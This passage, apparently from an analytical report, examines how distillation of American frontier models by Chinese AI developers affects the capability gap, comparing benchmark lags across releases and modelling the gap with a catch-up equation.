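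The review shows that the practice is common and has moved from universities into industry. It is weaker evidence about China's best models, because Reuters describes small systems with selected skills and the teacher models in these three examples were not always the newest. GPT-4o, for example, was well behind the frontier by February 2026.

### How much data is that?

In the Interconnects article *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, assessed Anthropic's February figures. He expects DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges to have had a negligible effect on its next model, and thinks they probably came from a small team's experiment. For comparison, DeepSeek used about 800,000 examples when it distilled R1 into smaller models.

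Moonshot and MiniMax took much more. Lambert assumes that each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens, in which case the two companies would have collected 150–400 billion tokens between them. Olmo 3's fine-tuning data came to 20 billion tokens, and Lambert considers ten times that a reasonable next step. He concludes that the Claude data could "meaningfully improve" the stage after pre-training. Under the same assumption, Alibaba's later exchanges would amount to roughly 290–720 billion tokens.

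Data on this scale is cheap by the standards of frontier development. Anthropic charged $50 per million output tokens for its Fable model in July 2026, according to Fortune's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 pushes Chinese AI into Fable-level territory* (2026). At that price, 150–400 billion tokens would cost $7.5–20 million, whereas developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions. Lambert describes distillation as a way to buy computing power. A developer that has money but is short of chips can buy answers generated on another company's chips.

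The amount of data is only a rough guide to its value, though. Lambert notes that training on a teacher's answers sometimes makes a follower worse, as it did in several of the experiments on copying. But about 60 worked solutions were enough to extend what Cai and colleagues' models could solve, so a small sample may matter a great deal if it helps a model solve a new kind of problem.

### The saving in computing power

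A more useful measure is how much less computing power a follower needs to reach a given level. Epoch AI tried to estimate this in April 2026. Followers have a large disadvantage to overcome, since Anthropic alone spent more than ten times as much on computing in 2025 as MiniMax and Z.ai combined.

The estimate rests on three comparisons:

- **R1's answers.** Qwen2.5 models trained on R1's answers matched ordinary models that had used far more computing power in pre-training. The saving was several-fold on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, but a hundredfold or more on MATH, a set of competition problems.
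- **Olmo 3.** It outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks after training on a sixth as many tokens. Distillation was only one part of its training, so Epoch AI treats sixfold as an upper bound.
- **OpenAI's "mini" models.** Judging by their speed, they may have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5 mini only about 56% of the time, a lead of some 42 Elo points.

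Training compute is roughly proportional to a model's parameters multiplied by its training tokens, so reducing either should reduce compute by about the same factor. But Epoch AI is unsure how comparable these examples are, and draws only the weak conclusion that distillation can reduce training compute several-fold across a broad range of skills. If the true reduction were fourfold, a tenfold compute disadvantage would be equivalent to a 2.5-fold one.

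Training on a stronger model's answers has several limits. Small followers lose much of their teacher's ability. A 32-billion-parameter follower trained on R1's answers scored 72.6% on AIME, compared with R1's 79.8%, but a 1.5-billion-parameter one scored 28.9%. Distilled models may also do better on familiar benchmarks than on other work, and the "mini" models are often weak at recalling facts. A leader can withhold its best model, and followers that want strong reasoning still have to build and run their own reinforcement learning.

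The saving also ends once the follower reaches the teacher's level. Epoch AI think a follower can get ahead only by innovating faster itself, and they doubt that developers with less computing power will manage it. Testing new ideas takes a lot of computing power, and some ideas, such as the basic design of today's language models, help more in larger training runs. OpenAI and Anthropic also pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. Most major advances have come from companies with plenty of chips, although a shortage of chips pushes smaller developers to take risks on efficient methods, and DeepSeek has invented some good ones.

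Followers can also copy ideas without copying outputs. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release, with little public information about it. Several companies released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But leaders can also learn from followers' papers, especially when the followers publish their models, so copying ideas helps both sides. Distillation is the most one-sided of the three routes, so it is the most likely to narrow a gap.

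Lambert is more open to the idea that a student model can overtake its teacher. Anthropic's mid-sized Claude Sonnet was for a time ahead of the larger Claude Opus, which he credits largely to good distillation from versions of Opus. He infers that a Chinese model could in principle pass the American frontier despite having learned from it, though he calls this unlikely and dependent on release dates. In the Claude example, Sonnet passed a fixed teacher rather than a moving frontier, because Anthropic had not yet replaced that Opus model. Anthropic also had full access to both models.

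### Main cause or one factor among several?

A US official told Reuters that Washington believes distillation is the main reason China has narrowed the gap. The NSA, CISA and FBI call it the core of the Chinese companies' strategy, "not merely a supplement". But two people familiar with Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Lambert also doubts that it was crucial to the companies' results.

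The agencies infer distillation's importance from the scale of the campaigns, but heavy use doesn't prove that the effect is large. A direct test would be to train the same model with and without the frontier data, and nobody has published such a comparison for a leading Chinese model.

The timing of changes in the capability gap is weak evidence against distillation as the main cause of its narrowing. On the Epoch AI chart that SCSP reproduce, the best Chinese models were about 26 ECI points behind in September 2023, about 3 points behind in January 2025, when R1 appeared, and about 9 points behind by November 2025. Nearly all of the narrowing therefore came before the campaigns that Anthropic disclosed, and the gap widened during a year in which, according to the agencies, several companies were distilling heavily. The evidence is weak because earlier copying may have gone unrecorded, and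 the gap might have widened further without distillation. SCSP caution that convergence does not establish causation, and they recognize genuine Chinese advances in engineering.

There is also a technical argument that Chinese developers could do without American outputs. They use those outputs mostly for the cold start, the initial training on worked examples, and the larger gains come from the reinforcement learning that follows, which uses the model's own answers. Lambert makes part of this argument, pointing out that generating those answers accounts for most of the cost of reinforcement learning and that another model can't supply them. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero without worked examples, and a developer that wants them can collect its own model's successes or hire experts. China has plenty of experts, although paying people to write solutions is slower and more expensive than asking a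 model.

This argument is strong for maths and programming, where base models already solve some problems and tests can check the rest. It is weaker where the follower lacks good tasks. Reliable and varied tasks are often harder to find than a model's first correct solutions, and if Anthropic is right, followers have been collecting tasks from Claude as well as answers. Losing access to Claude would then affect their reinforcement learning too, until they found another source. Distillation has probably saved Chinese developers time and computing power, but they could probably replace it.

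### A follower ahead of its alleged teacher

In April 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote in a White House memo that models distilled without permission "do not replicate the full performance of the original" and only appear comparable on selected benchmarks, according to Asia Times. The next day, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) offered a counterexample in GLM-5.1, an open-weight model from Z.ai that had allegedly learned from Claude Opus 4.6.

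Lebovic tested the models on ten scenarios based on real security flaws his team had found, including one at a major American bank. The flaws were not public, so a model could not have learned them from its training data. To get full marks, a model had to find and exploit the flaw without help, using up to 25 million tokens. GLM-5.1 outscored Opus 4.6, and so did Alibaba's Qwen 3.6 Plus, which had allegedly learned from the same teacher.

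American developers train their models to refuse some requests that could help hackers, and a model that refuses a task fails it, however capable it is. A higher score could therefore reflect fewer refusals rather than greater ability. Lebovic's article does not report how often either model refused.

Z.ai's own tests have the same problem. On CyberGym, a public cybersecurity benchmark, GLM-5.1 scored 68.7, Opus 4.6 66.6 and GPT-5.4 66.3, according to *Z.ai's GLM-5.1 evaluates interim results and may change its approach*. The Decoder's *Zhipu AI's GLM-5.1 can rethink its own coding strategy* reports that Z.ai acknowledged that GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had refused some tasks, which probably lowered their scores. Z.ai did not mention refusals by Opus 4.6, so refusals don't clearly explain GLM-5.1's lead over its alleged teacher, but that lead is small, at about two points.

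GLM-5.1 was probably no better than Opus 4.6 at cybersecurity in general, since independent tests suggest that Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.2, only matched Opus 4.6. CAISI, the American government's centre for testing AI, rated the cybersecurity skills of GLM-5.2 as similar to those of Opus 4.6. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, put it in the same range but found it less reliable, and it solved none of the challenges in a suite of long tasks. In a simulated network attack run by UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, it kept pace with Opus 4.6 for eleven steps and then stalled.

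Z.ai's models rarely refuse requests, which may well account for some of GLM-5.1's lead. GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive cybersecurity tasks set by the nonprofit SaferAI, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*. But refusing less doesn't consistently put Z.ai ahead. American models lead at writing working attacks, where one would expect refusals to hold them back most. In August 2026, GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym to 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but on ExploitBench, which tests whether models can build attacks, it scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*.

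The White House statement is too strong as a general rule. A follower did better than its alleged teacher on Lebovic's ten scenarios, whatever the reason, and the independent tests suggest that Z.ai had at least roughly matched that teacher in cybersecurity by June. The statement is more accurate about overall performance. Researchers at the security company Graphistry suspected that GLM-5.2 was a distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026), and the September advisory also accuses Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from GPT-5.5. Yet CAISI placed GLM-5.2's overall ability near that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released the previous December. Kimi K3 scored 158 on the ECI, compared with 163 for Claude Fable 5, its alleged teacher.

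Even a clear win by GLM-5.1 would not have shown that copying alone can beat a teacher. Z.ai has not confirmed that Opus 4.6 was GLM-5.1's teacher, and Z.ai's own reinforcement learning could explain such a win. The model GLM-5.1 beat had also been out since February, and by the time Lebovic published his results in late April, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 were both ahead of GLM-5.1 on the same scenarios.

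### American borrowing from Chinese models

Hsiao (2026) points out in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that American companies also distill Chinese models. Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, used Moonshot's Kimi to help build its Composer 2 agent, according to Fortune. Thinking Machines Lab used Kimi K2.5 to generate early training data for Inkling, a model it released in July 2026.

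These companies have an easier job than developers that copy Claude, because Kimi is open-weight. They can see its full probabilities, use on-policy distillation, or continue training the model itself. But neither company leads the frontier, so these examples are little evidence of whether the leaders gain anything from weaker Chinese models. They mainly suggest that followers in both countries learn from whatever stronger model they can use. Since Moonshot had allegedly trained on Claude's outputs, some of what Inkling learned from Kimi may have originally come from another American company.

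## How far behind followers have been

Estimates of how far followers trail the frontier range from about one to fourteen months, and much of the difference comes from how people measure the gap. Nearly all compare groups of developers, either open-weight with closed or Chinese with American, so they reflect everything a follower does to keep up, including its own research, and not just training on a stronger model's outputs.

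### Counting back from a release

Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 on 27 January 2026, and it scores 148.2 on the ECI, according to Epoch AI. The first leading model to score at least that high was GPT-5, at 150.0, which OpenAI released on 7 August 2025. Kimi K2.5 therefore lagged GPT-5 by 173 days, or 5.7 months.

A follower rarely matches a leader's old score exactly, so its measured lag depends on which leading model it is compared with. Kimi K2.5 had overtaken Grok 4 (147.4), which xAI released on 9 July 2025, but not GPT-5. Counting from Grok 4's release gives a lag of 6.6 months instead. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports both ends of such a range. Epoch AI's comparison of China with the United States counts from the newest American model that a Chinese one has matched, which gives the longer figure. The largest lag in that comparison, 14 months,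 runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed it.

Followers may take much longer to match today's best model than the lag suggests. When OpenAI released o3, which scores 147.3, on 16 April 2025, the best Chinese model was DeepSeek-R1. OpenAI had reached R1's level with o1, 4.3 months before o3's release. The first Chinese model to pass o3 was Kimi K2.5 in January 2026, 9.4 months after o3 and about five months later than the 4.3-month lag would have suggested. Backward counts don't capture this delay because they leave out every level that no follower has reached yet.

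They also leave out models that leaders have finished but not released. Anthropic's employees had access to a version of Claude Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, and the company announced it on 7 April. scaling01 converted a score from Anthropic's own version of the ECI and estimates that the model would score about 161 on the ECI itself. Anthropic had therefore been using a stronger model for 4.7 months when Moonshot released Kimi K3, which scores about 155.5, on 16 July.

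Delays like this are not new. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) notes that OpenAI waited 218 days after training GPT-4 to release it. Such delays lengthen the real lag only if leaders hold their models back for longer than followers do. That seems likely, and scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing in the United States could add another month.

### Release by release

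The table applies the first rule to the main Chinese open-weight releases since DeepSeek V3, counting each one's lag from the earliest leading model that scored at least as high.

| Follower | Released | ECI | First leading model at that level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | 132 | o1-preview (September 2024) | 3.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139 | o1 (December 2024) | 1.5 |
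| DeepSeek-R1, updated | May 2025 | 142 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) | 2.1 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 146 | o3 (April 2025) | 3.3 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 146 | o3 (April 2025) | 7.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148 | GPT-5 (August 2025) | 5.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | 152 | Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | 5.0 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 156 | GPT-5.3 Codex or GPT-5.4 Pro (February or March 2026) | 4.4–5.3 |

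Kimi K3's score is scaling01's calculation from the first few results, so its lag is a range. The other scores come from Epoch AI.

The lag was shortest when R1 appeared and longest at the end of 2025. Between July and December that year, the best Chinese score rose by less than a point, while the frontier score rose by about six. The lag has shortened since, but Kimi K3's lag was still about three times as long as R1's.

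These figures are sensitive to small differences in score. Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which came out on 7 April 2026, scored 149.9, just below GPT-5, and so had a lag of 8.0 months. Kimi K2.6 came out two weeks later and scored 1.7 points higher, which put it above GPT-5 and made its lag three months shorter. Scores also change because Epoch AI recalculates the whole index as new results arrive. The updated R1's score rose from 139.6 in the October 2025 calculation to 142.2 in the May 2026 one, though the model was the same.

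According to Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, most people who comment on the gap use a different index, from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It is a weighted average of about ten tests. The lags below use the version from June and July 2026. The lag for Kimi K3 comes from scaling01, and the others come from yaroslavvb.

| Follower | Released | Score | First leading model at that level | Lag (months) |
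|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | December 2024 | – | Claude 3 Opus | 9.8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | 44 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 51 | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 57 | Claude Fable 5 | 1.2 |

Neither index consistently shows a larger gap. DeepSeek V3 was 3.4 months behind on the ECI and 9.8 on the Artificial Analysis index, while Kimi K3 was at least 4.4 months behind on the ECI and only 1.2 on the Artificial Analysis index. V3's results probably differ because tests hard enough for 2026 models are too hard for older ones, which all score near the bottom in a partly random order. For Kimi K3, the choice of tasks probably matters more. By scaling01's count, agent tasks and short programming problems made up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and Kimi K3 is strong at both. The early ECI results included FrontierMath, a set of very hard maths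 problems, on which Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, a model seven months older.

### The averages side by side

Single releases are erratic, so most published estimates average over many of them or over many days.

| Groups and tests | Date | When a follower counts as level | Lag (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-weight and closed, ECI | October 2025 | The difference in scores is not statistically significant | 3.5 |
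| Open-weight and closed, ECI | May 2026 | It scores higher in at least 5% of resampled results | 4 |
| Chinese and American, ECI | Data to December 2025 | It is within one point | 7 (range 4–14) |
| Open-weight and closed, nine public benchmarks | 2026 | It reaches the same score on one benchmark | 4–6 |
| Open-weight and closed, eight private benchmarks | 2026 | It reaches the same score on one benchmark | 8–10 |
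| Open-weight and closed, cybersecurity | October 2026 | It matches an earlier frontier score on a cyber version of the ECI | 6–7 |

Epoch AI produced all of these estimates except the two for public and private benchmarks. Its first estimate, rounded to three months, has a 90% confidence interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, so the rise to four months by May 2026 may not be a real change. The gap in ECI points was also similar, at about seven in the first estimate and eight in the second.

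The figures for public and private benchmarks come from an analysis that treats each benchmark separately. The analysts set thresholds on each one, usually every five percentage points, and measured how long after the first closed model the first open-weight model crossed each threshold. This gave about 110 lags on 17 benchmarks. On both kinds of benchmark, the lag was shortest around January 2025, when R1 appeared, and has grown since.

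Cloutier and colleagues at the research firm SemiAnalysis instead measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each new kind. The updated R1 matched o1-preview, OpenAI's first reasoning model, after 8.5 months. Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5, which they treat as the first reliable agent, after 4.8 months. These times also depend on the tests used. On the ECI, the original R1 had already passed o1-preview 4.3 months after o1-preview's release.

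The lag on particular skills tends to be longer than four months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists the cybersecurity estimate for GLM-5.3 and a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. UK AISI put GLM-5.2 four to seven months behind in cybersecurity, down from the six to ten months it had measured for earlier open-weight models. GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) on short tasks, but only Opus 4.5 (November 2025) on long simulated attacks.

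### Why the estimates disagree

Much of the difference between Epoch AI's four-month lag for open-weight models and the seven-month lag for Chinese models comes from the definition of catching up. The four-month figure counts an open-weight model as level once its score is close enough that chance could explain the shortfall. If the open-weight model must have the higher score, the lag is six months.

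Averaging over days also lengthens lags, because a follower falls another day behind for every day without a release. Kimi K2.5's lag was 5.7 months when it came out and 8.0 months ten weeks later, just before GLM-5.1's release.

The measured lag used to depend more than it does now on whether one counts all open-weight models or only Chinese ones. In July 2024, Meta released Llama 3.1-405B, an open-weight American model. Epoch AI rated it level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so the open-weight lag was zero until OpenAI released o1-mini that September. Chinese developers, however, had only passed GPT-4 in May 2024. In the analysis of 17 benchmarks, counting only Chinese open-weight models makes the lag notably longer before Llama 3.1 and hardly changes it afterwards. According to Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026), the ten best open-weight models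 on its index were all Chinese by April 2026. An average lag that goes back to 2023 is therefore a worse guide to the present than an average for 2026 alone.

Estimates of the gap differ most between public and private tests. A developer can train its model on tasks similar to those in a public benchmark, or fail to remove the benchmark's questions from its training data. If followers do this more than leaders, public benchmarks will make them look closer to the frontier than they are. Epoch AI says its estimate of the gap may be too low, both for this reason and because of unreleased models.

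Lambert thinks that Chinese developers focus slightly more on benchmarks because they want people to see them as close behind the leaders. He says they also benefit from how training tasks are sold. The leading American companies pay very high prices for new tasks, and followers buy the same ones later at a steep discount. If someone can build a training task that resembles a benchmark, followers can keep up on that benchmark. But he calls it naive to credit their success to this alone, since their models also do unexpectedly well on many obscure tests.

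Several other things could produce a longer lag on private tests:

- Testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, whose versions sometimes work slightly worse than the originals.
- All of the benchmarks that the analysts classed as reasoning were private, so the longer lag could reflect the kind of task and not the secrecy.
- OpenAI had access to some of FrontierMath, which may have helped closed models reach its thresholds early.

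Private tests don't always favour the leaders. AA-Briefcase, a private test by Artificial Analysis, gives models office projects with thousands of files. Kimi K3 scored 1543 Elo points on it, second only to Claude Fable 5 with 1574, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026). With those scores, Kimi K3 would win about 46% of direct comparisons with Claude Fable 5. But it did badly on FrontierMath, which is also private. The difference between eight months and four therefore probably comes partly from training towards public tests and partly from which tasks happen to be private.

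A single index number can hide large differences between tasks, even when models take the same tests. In April 2026 the best open-weight models scored 54 on the Artificial Analysis index, and GPT-5.5 scored 60. On CritPt, a set of research-level physics problems, the top three open-weight models scored between 4% and 12%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.5. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they scored 34–36%, compared with 44% for GPT-5.5.

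### The figures from late 2026

*美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American models ahead again?") (祁, 2026) reports scores on the Artificial Analysis index from early December 2026. Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65 points, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon with 62 each. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47. In July, Kimi K3 had been three points behind the best model, so the gap apparently grew sixfold in under five months.

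Part of the explanation is that Artificial Analysis had changed the index. In September Artificial Analysis (2026) doubled the weight of private tests to 40%, saying it wanted to stop developers from gaming the results. Version 5, released on 27 October, was the first made up mostly of private material. According to Artificial Analysis, it has nine tests in four equally weighted categories: knowledge work, programming, science and general knowledge. 祁, a Chinese AI entrepreneur, notes that the same Kimi model had ranked fourth on the previous version, but he thinks the new tests are fairer because they measure long, difficult work that older benchmarks missed.

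Raschka warns that scores from different versions are not comparable. Even the minor August update raised scores slightly, with GLM-5.2 going from 51 points in July to 53 in Willison's August notes. But the same two models can be compared before and after the larger changes. Kimi K3 had 57 points in July (Artificial Analysis, 2026), and Claude Opus 5 had 63 in August (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Artificial Analysis' later *Claude Opus 5 vs Kimi K3* lists Kimi K3 at 44 and Claude Opus 5 at 51. Kimi K3 lost 13 points and Claude Opus 5 lost 12, so the gap between them grew from six points to seven.

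On this evidence, new models account for more of the 18-point gap than new tests do. If those later scores are on the same scale as December's, Kimi K3.1 Pro scores three points higher than Kimi K3, while Fable 5.2 scores 14 points higher than Opus 5. Fable 5.2 also reached first place after the revision, since Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was first on 28 October. But one pair of models is weak evidence, and the new tests may have lowered other Chinese models' scores more.

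The grading could also favour the leaders. AA-Briefcase makes up 15% of the index, and its three judges are models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Artificial Analysis uses three to reduce the effect of any judge's preference for its own family, but if each favoured its own company's models, Chinese models would still be at a disadvantage. The effect is probably small, since Kimi K3 came second on an earlier version of this test.

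The 18-point gap is compatible with Raschka's count of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, because a lag leaves out the leaders' later gains.

Two months earlier, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) had reported the opposite trend. Citing Bloomberg Intelligence, it said the gap between the best American and Chinese models had narrowed from 15% early in the year to 9% in May, then to a record low of about 3% after DeepSeek released V4.1 Flash in September. The article doesn't say which scores the percentages are based on. It also quotes Stanford's *AI Index*, which put the American lead at 2.7% in March. That is lower than the record low Bloomberg Intelligence found half a year later, so the two sources must be measuring different things.

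Percentage differences mean little on scales like these, because the zero point is arbitrary. On the ECI, Kimi K3 scores 155.5, which is 2.8% below Claude Fable 5's 160, and the original GPT-4 scores 126, which is only 21% below. Yet Kimi K3 was more than four months behind, and GPT-4 was more than three years old. On the Artificial Analysis index, Kimi K3.1 Pro's 47 points are 28% below Fable 5.2's 65, so almost the same pair of models could be 3% apart on one scale and 28% apart on another.

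How far behind followers appear also depends on the date of the comparison. They look closest just after their own releases and furthest away just after the leaders'. In October, Kimi K3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash were recent, and the leaders' November models were not yet out. Kimi K2.6 came out on 20 April three points behind the best models on the Artificial Analysis index, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K2.6* (2026), and was six points behind three days later. The ECI lags in the release table, which cover a year and a half, suggest that the gap has neither collapsed nor steadily widened.

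### Overall leads and single wins

No Chinese model has taken first place on the ECI or the Artificial Analysis index in any of these results. The highest-ranked was Kimi K2 Thinking, which came second to GPT-5 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2025. Llama 3.1-405B matched the leader on the ECI in 2024, but it was not a typical follower, because Meta trained it with more computing power than Anthropic is thought to have used for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

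The gap is less clear in narrower rankings. According to China Daily, Stanford's *AI Index* found that American and Chinese models had traded places at the top of rankings several times since early 2025. Cloutier and colleagues write that Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 on their own combination of four agent benchmarks, though they still prefer Fable for daily work. They attribute this mismatch partly to Anthropic's better software around the model and largely to the limits of benchmarks.

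A follower can also pass one of the leading companies without reaching the frontier. In September 2026, Moonshot and Z.ai both ranked above Google on the Artificial Analysis index, but less than two months later Google ranked first.

Wins on single benchmarks are common:

- Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93% on a test of customer service for a telephone company, the highest result that Artificial Analysis had recorded, according to Pandaily's *Kimi K2 Thinking Ranks No. 2 Globally, No. 1 Among Open-Source Models*.
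- Kimi K3 came first on AutomationBench-AA, which tests work across several business applications, with 53%.
- Kimi K3 also led a ranking of web page design, ahead of Claude Fable 5, and was level with Fable at writing fast code for graphics chips.

Moonshot's own comparison shows how much such wins depend on which benchmarks are chosen. On the 35 benchmarks it published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. But 24 of the 35 tested vision or agent tasks, and scaling01 points out that none tested long documents, cybersecurity or advanced mathematics. GPT-5.6 Sol lost to Kimi K3 on more than half of the benchmarks but still ranked above it on the Artificial Analysis index.

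## Forecasting the gap

Since the end of 2024, the main Chinese releases have trailed the frontier by 1.5 to 8 months on the ECI. Projecting the same range into 2027 is a reasonable start, but it assumes that whatever has kept the lag in that range will not change. A simple model of the gap shows what might have kept it there, and roughly what would happen if followers lost access to the leaders' models or if the leaders slowed down.

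### The gap equation

Suppose the leader gains *g* points a month on some index. The follower gains *h* points a month through its own work, which includes its research, its computing power and its training on mechanical checks and human data. It also learns from the leader, by distilling the leader's models and copying its ideas, and this adds *k* points a month for every point of the gap *G*. The gap then changes at a rate of

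d*G*/d*t* = *g* − *h* − *kG*

points a month. The learning term depends on the gap because a follower far behind has a lot to copy, while a follower that has drawn level has nothing. With a *k* of 0.1, a follower 8 points behind gains 0.8 points a month by learning, and a follower 2 points behind gains only 0.2.

If *g* is larger than *h*, a small gap grows and a large gap shrinks, until it settles at

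*G* = (*g* − *h*)/*k*.

Learning can therefore narrow the gap but never reverse it. A follower can overtake the leader only if its own work produces faster progress than the leader's (*h* > *g*).

The idea comes from economics. Nelson and Phelps (1966), in *Investment in Humans, Technological Diffusion, and Economic Growth*, modelled how the technology in use catches up with the best available knowledge. The rate of catch-up is proportional to the gap between them and is higher where people are better educated. In the long run, the percentage gap settles at a constant. Their model has no *h* because its technology users only adopt knowledge and don't create any. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper about agreements to restrain AI development, includes both *h* and the catch-up term, and applies nearly the same equation to AI developers.

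If *g* = 2, *h* = 1.2 and *k* = 0.1, values chosen only for illustration, the gap settles at 0.8/0.1, or 8 points, which is a lag of four months. Epoch AI found the same average gap and lag for open-weight models in early 2026, but that doesn't confirm the three values. The frontier gained only about one point a month on the ECI between GPT-5 and Claude Fable 5, about half the rate assumed here.

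When one of the values changes, the gap moves from its old level *G*₀ towards the new one, *G*\*, according to

*G*(*t*) = *G*\* + (*G*₀ − *G*\*) e^(−*kt*).

It covers 63% of the distance in 1/*k* months, which is ten months in this example.

| Change | Where the gap settles | Gap after a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
| Learning becomes half as effective (*k* = 0.05) | 16 | 11.6 |
| Learning stops (*k* = 0) | Nowhere; it grows by 0.8 a month | 17.6 |
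| The leader slows to the follower's own pace (*g* = 1.2) | 0 | 2.4 |
| The leader doubles its pace (*g* = 4) | 28 | 22 |

These changes take a long time to have their full effect. When learning becomes half as effective, the gap eventually doubles, but it grows by less than 50% in the first year.

If the leader stops completely, the follower takes 5.1 months to catch up, even though it was only four months behind. *Agreements Have a Clock* explains that catching up takes longer than the lag because the follower learns more slowly as it approaches the leader.

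### What a steady gap cannot show

We can infer only the ratio (*g* − *h*)/*k* from a steady gap. Even if we also know the leader's pace, *g*, many combinations of *h* and *k* produce the same gap. For example, each of the three followers below stays 8 points behind a leader that gains 2 points a month, so their release histories would look identical.

| | Mostly own work | Mixed | Mostly learning |
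|---|---|---|---|
| Own work, *h* | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| Learning rate, *k* | 0.025 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Share of progress that comes from learning | 10% | 40% | 80% |
| Gap a year after learning stops | 10.4 | 17.6 | 27.2 |
| Gap a year after the leader slows to 1.2 | −0.3 | 2.4 | 4.4 |
| Months to catch a leader that halts | 4.2 | 5.1 | 8.0 |

The share of a follower's progress that comes from learning is *k* times the lag. Benchmarks can measure the lag but not *k*, so we can't tell from a release history how much distillation matters. SCSP acknowledge in their report on distillation that benchmark data alone cannot separate domestic progress from gains due to distillation.

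This is why people can look at the same record and disagree about the cause. Anthropic says Chinese developers are close to the frontier because of their talent, loopholes in chip export controls, and distillation. Talent and chips belong to *h* and distillation to *k*, so this fits every column of the table. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that distillation is a useful way to start training a model to reason but not the main driver of Chinese progress, which would put Chinese developers towards the left of the table. *America First*, a newsletter article about Kimi K3, says the model clearly borrows something from American ones and asks how anyone could measure how much.

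Estimating *k* requires a further assumption. *Agreements Have a Clock* uses a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that a follower four to eight months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that had halted. If the follower's own work were fast, it would catch up sooner, so a year implies that it had been learning a lot from the leader. Learning would account for 94% of the follower's progress with a lag of four months, 80% with six and 58% with eight. In a version where progress accelerates, the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month, and learning accounts for 81% of its progress at first. These percentages depend on the one-year figure, which is untested because no frontier developer has halted for long enough.

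Comparing research speeds gives a lower number. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that a leading American developer has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally good. With a *g* of 2, the follower's own work would then contribute 2/1.9, or about 1.05 points a month. To hold the gap steady, learning would have to supply the other 47% of the follower's progress. Neither estimate is precise enough to predict what losing access would do.

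The equation itself could also be wrong. *The Gala, the Suburbs, and the “Months Behind” Myth in LLM Labs*, a newsletter article based on conversations in the Chinese industry, treats the steady lag as a delay set by how soon followers get access to new models and how long their own development cycle takes. Epoch AI point out that even a follower that understood a new model on the day of its release would need perhaps three months for a training run. If the leader doubled its pace, a pure delay would double the gap and leave the lag unchanged, while the equation, with *h* unchanged, predicts a lag of seven months and a gap of 28 points. Real followers probably face both a delay and a limit on how much they can absorb.

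### Events that would tell more

Measuring how much of a follower's progress comes from learning from the leader's models and how much comes from its own work requires an event that affects only one of them. Losing access to the leader's models comes closest. Each of the three followers in the table gains 12 points in the six months before the loss, and they gain 10.8, 7.2 and 2.4 points in the six months after it. The difference between 10.8 and 7.2 is small compared with the uncertainty in a single ECI score (the range for Kimi K2.6 was 11 points wide), so the test would need several models from several developers.

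Followers can also get around real restrictions. SCSP describe "transfer stations", relay services that hide who is sending requests to an American model, and count roughly 49,000 fraudulent accounts in Anthropic's disclosures from February and June. If followers kept their access through such relays, their steady progress would be no evidence about the value of distillation. They might also still have months of collected answers to train on. And if a government tightened chip controls at the same time, *h* would fall along with *k*, and nobody could tell which change had slowed the follower.

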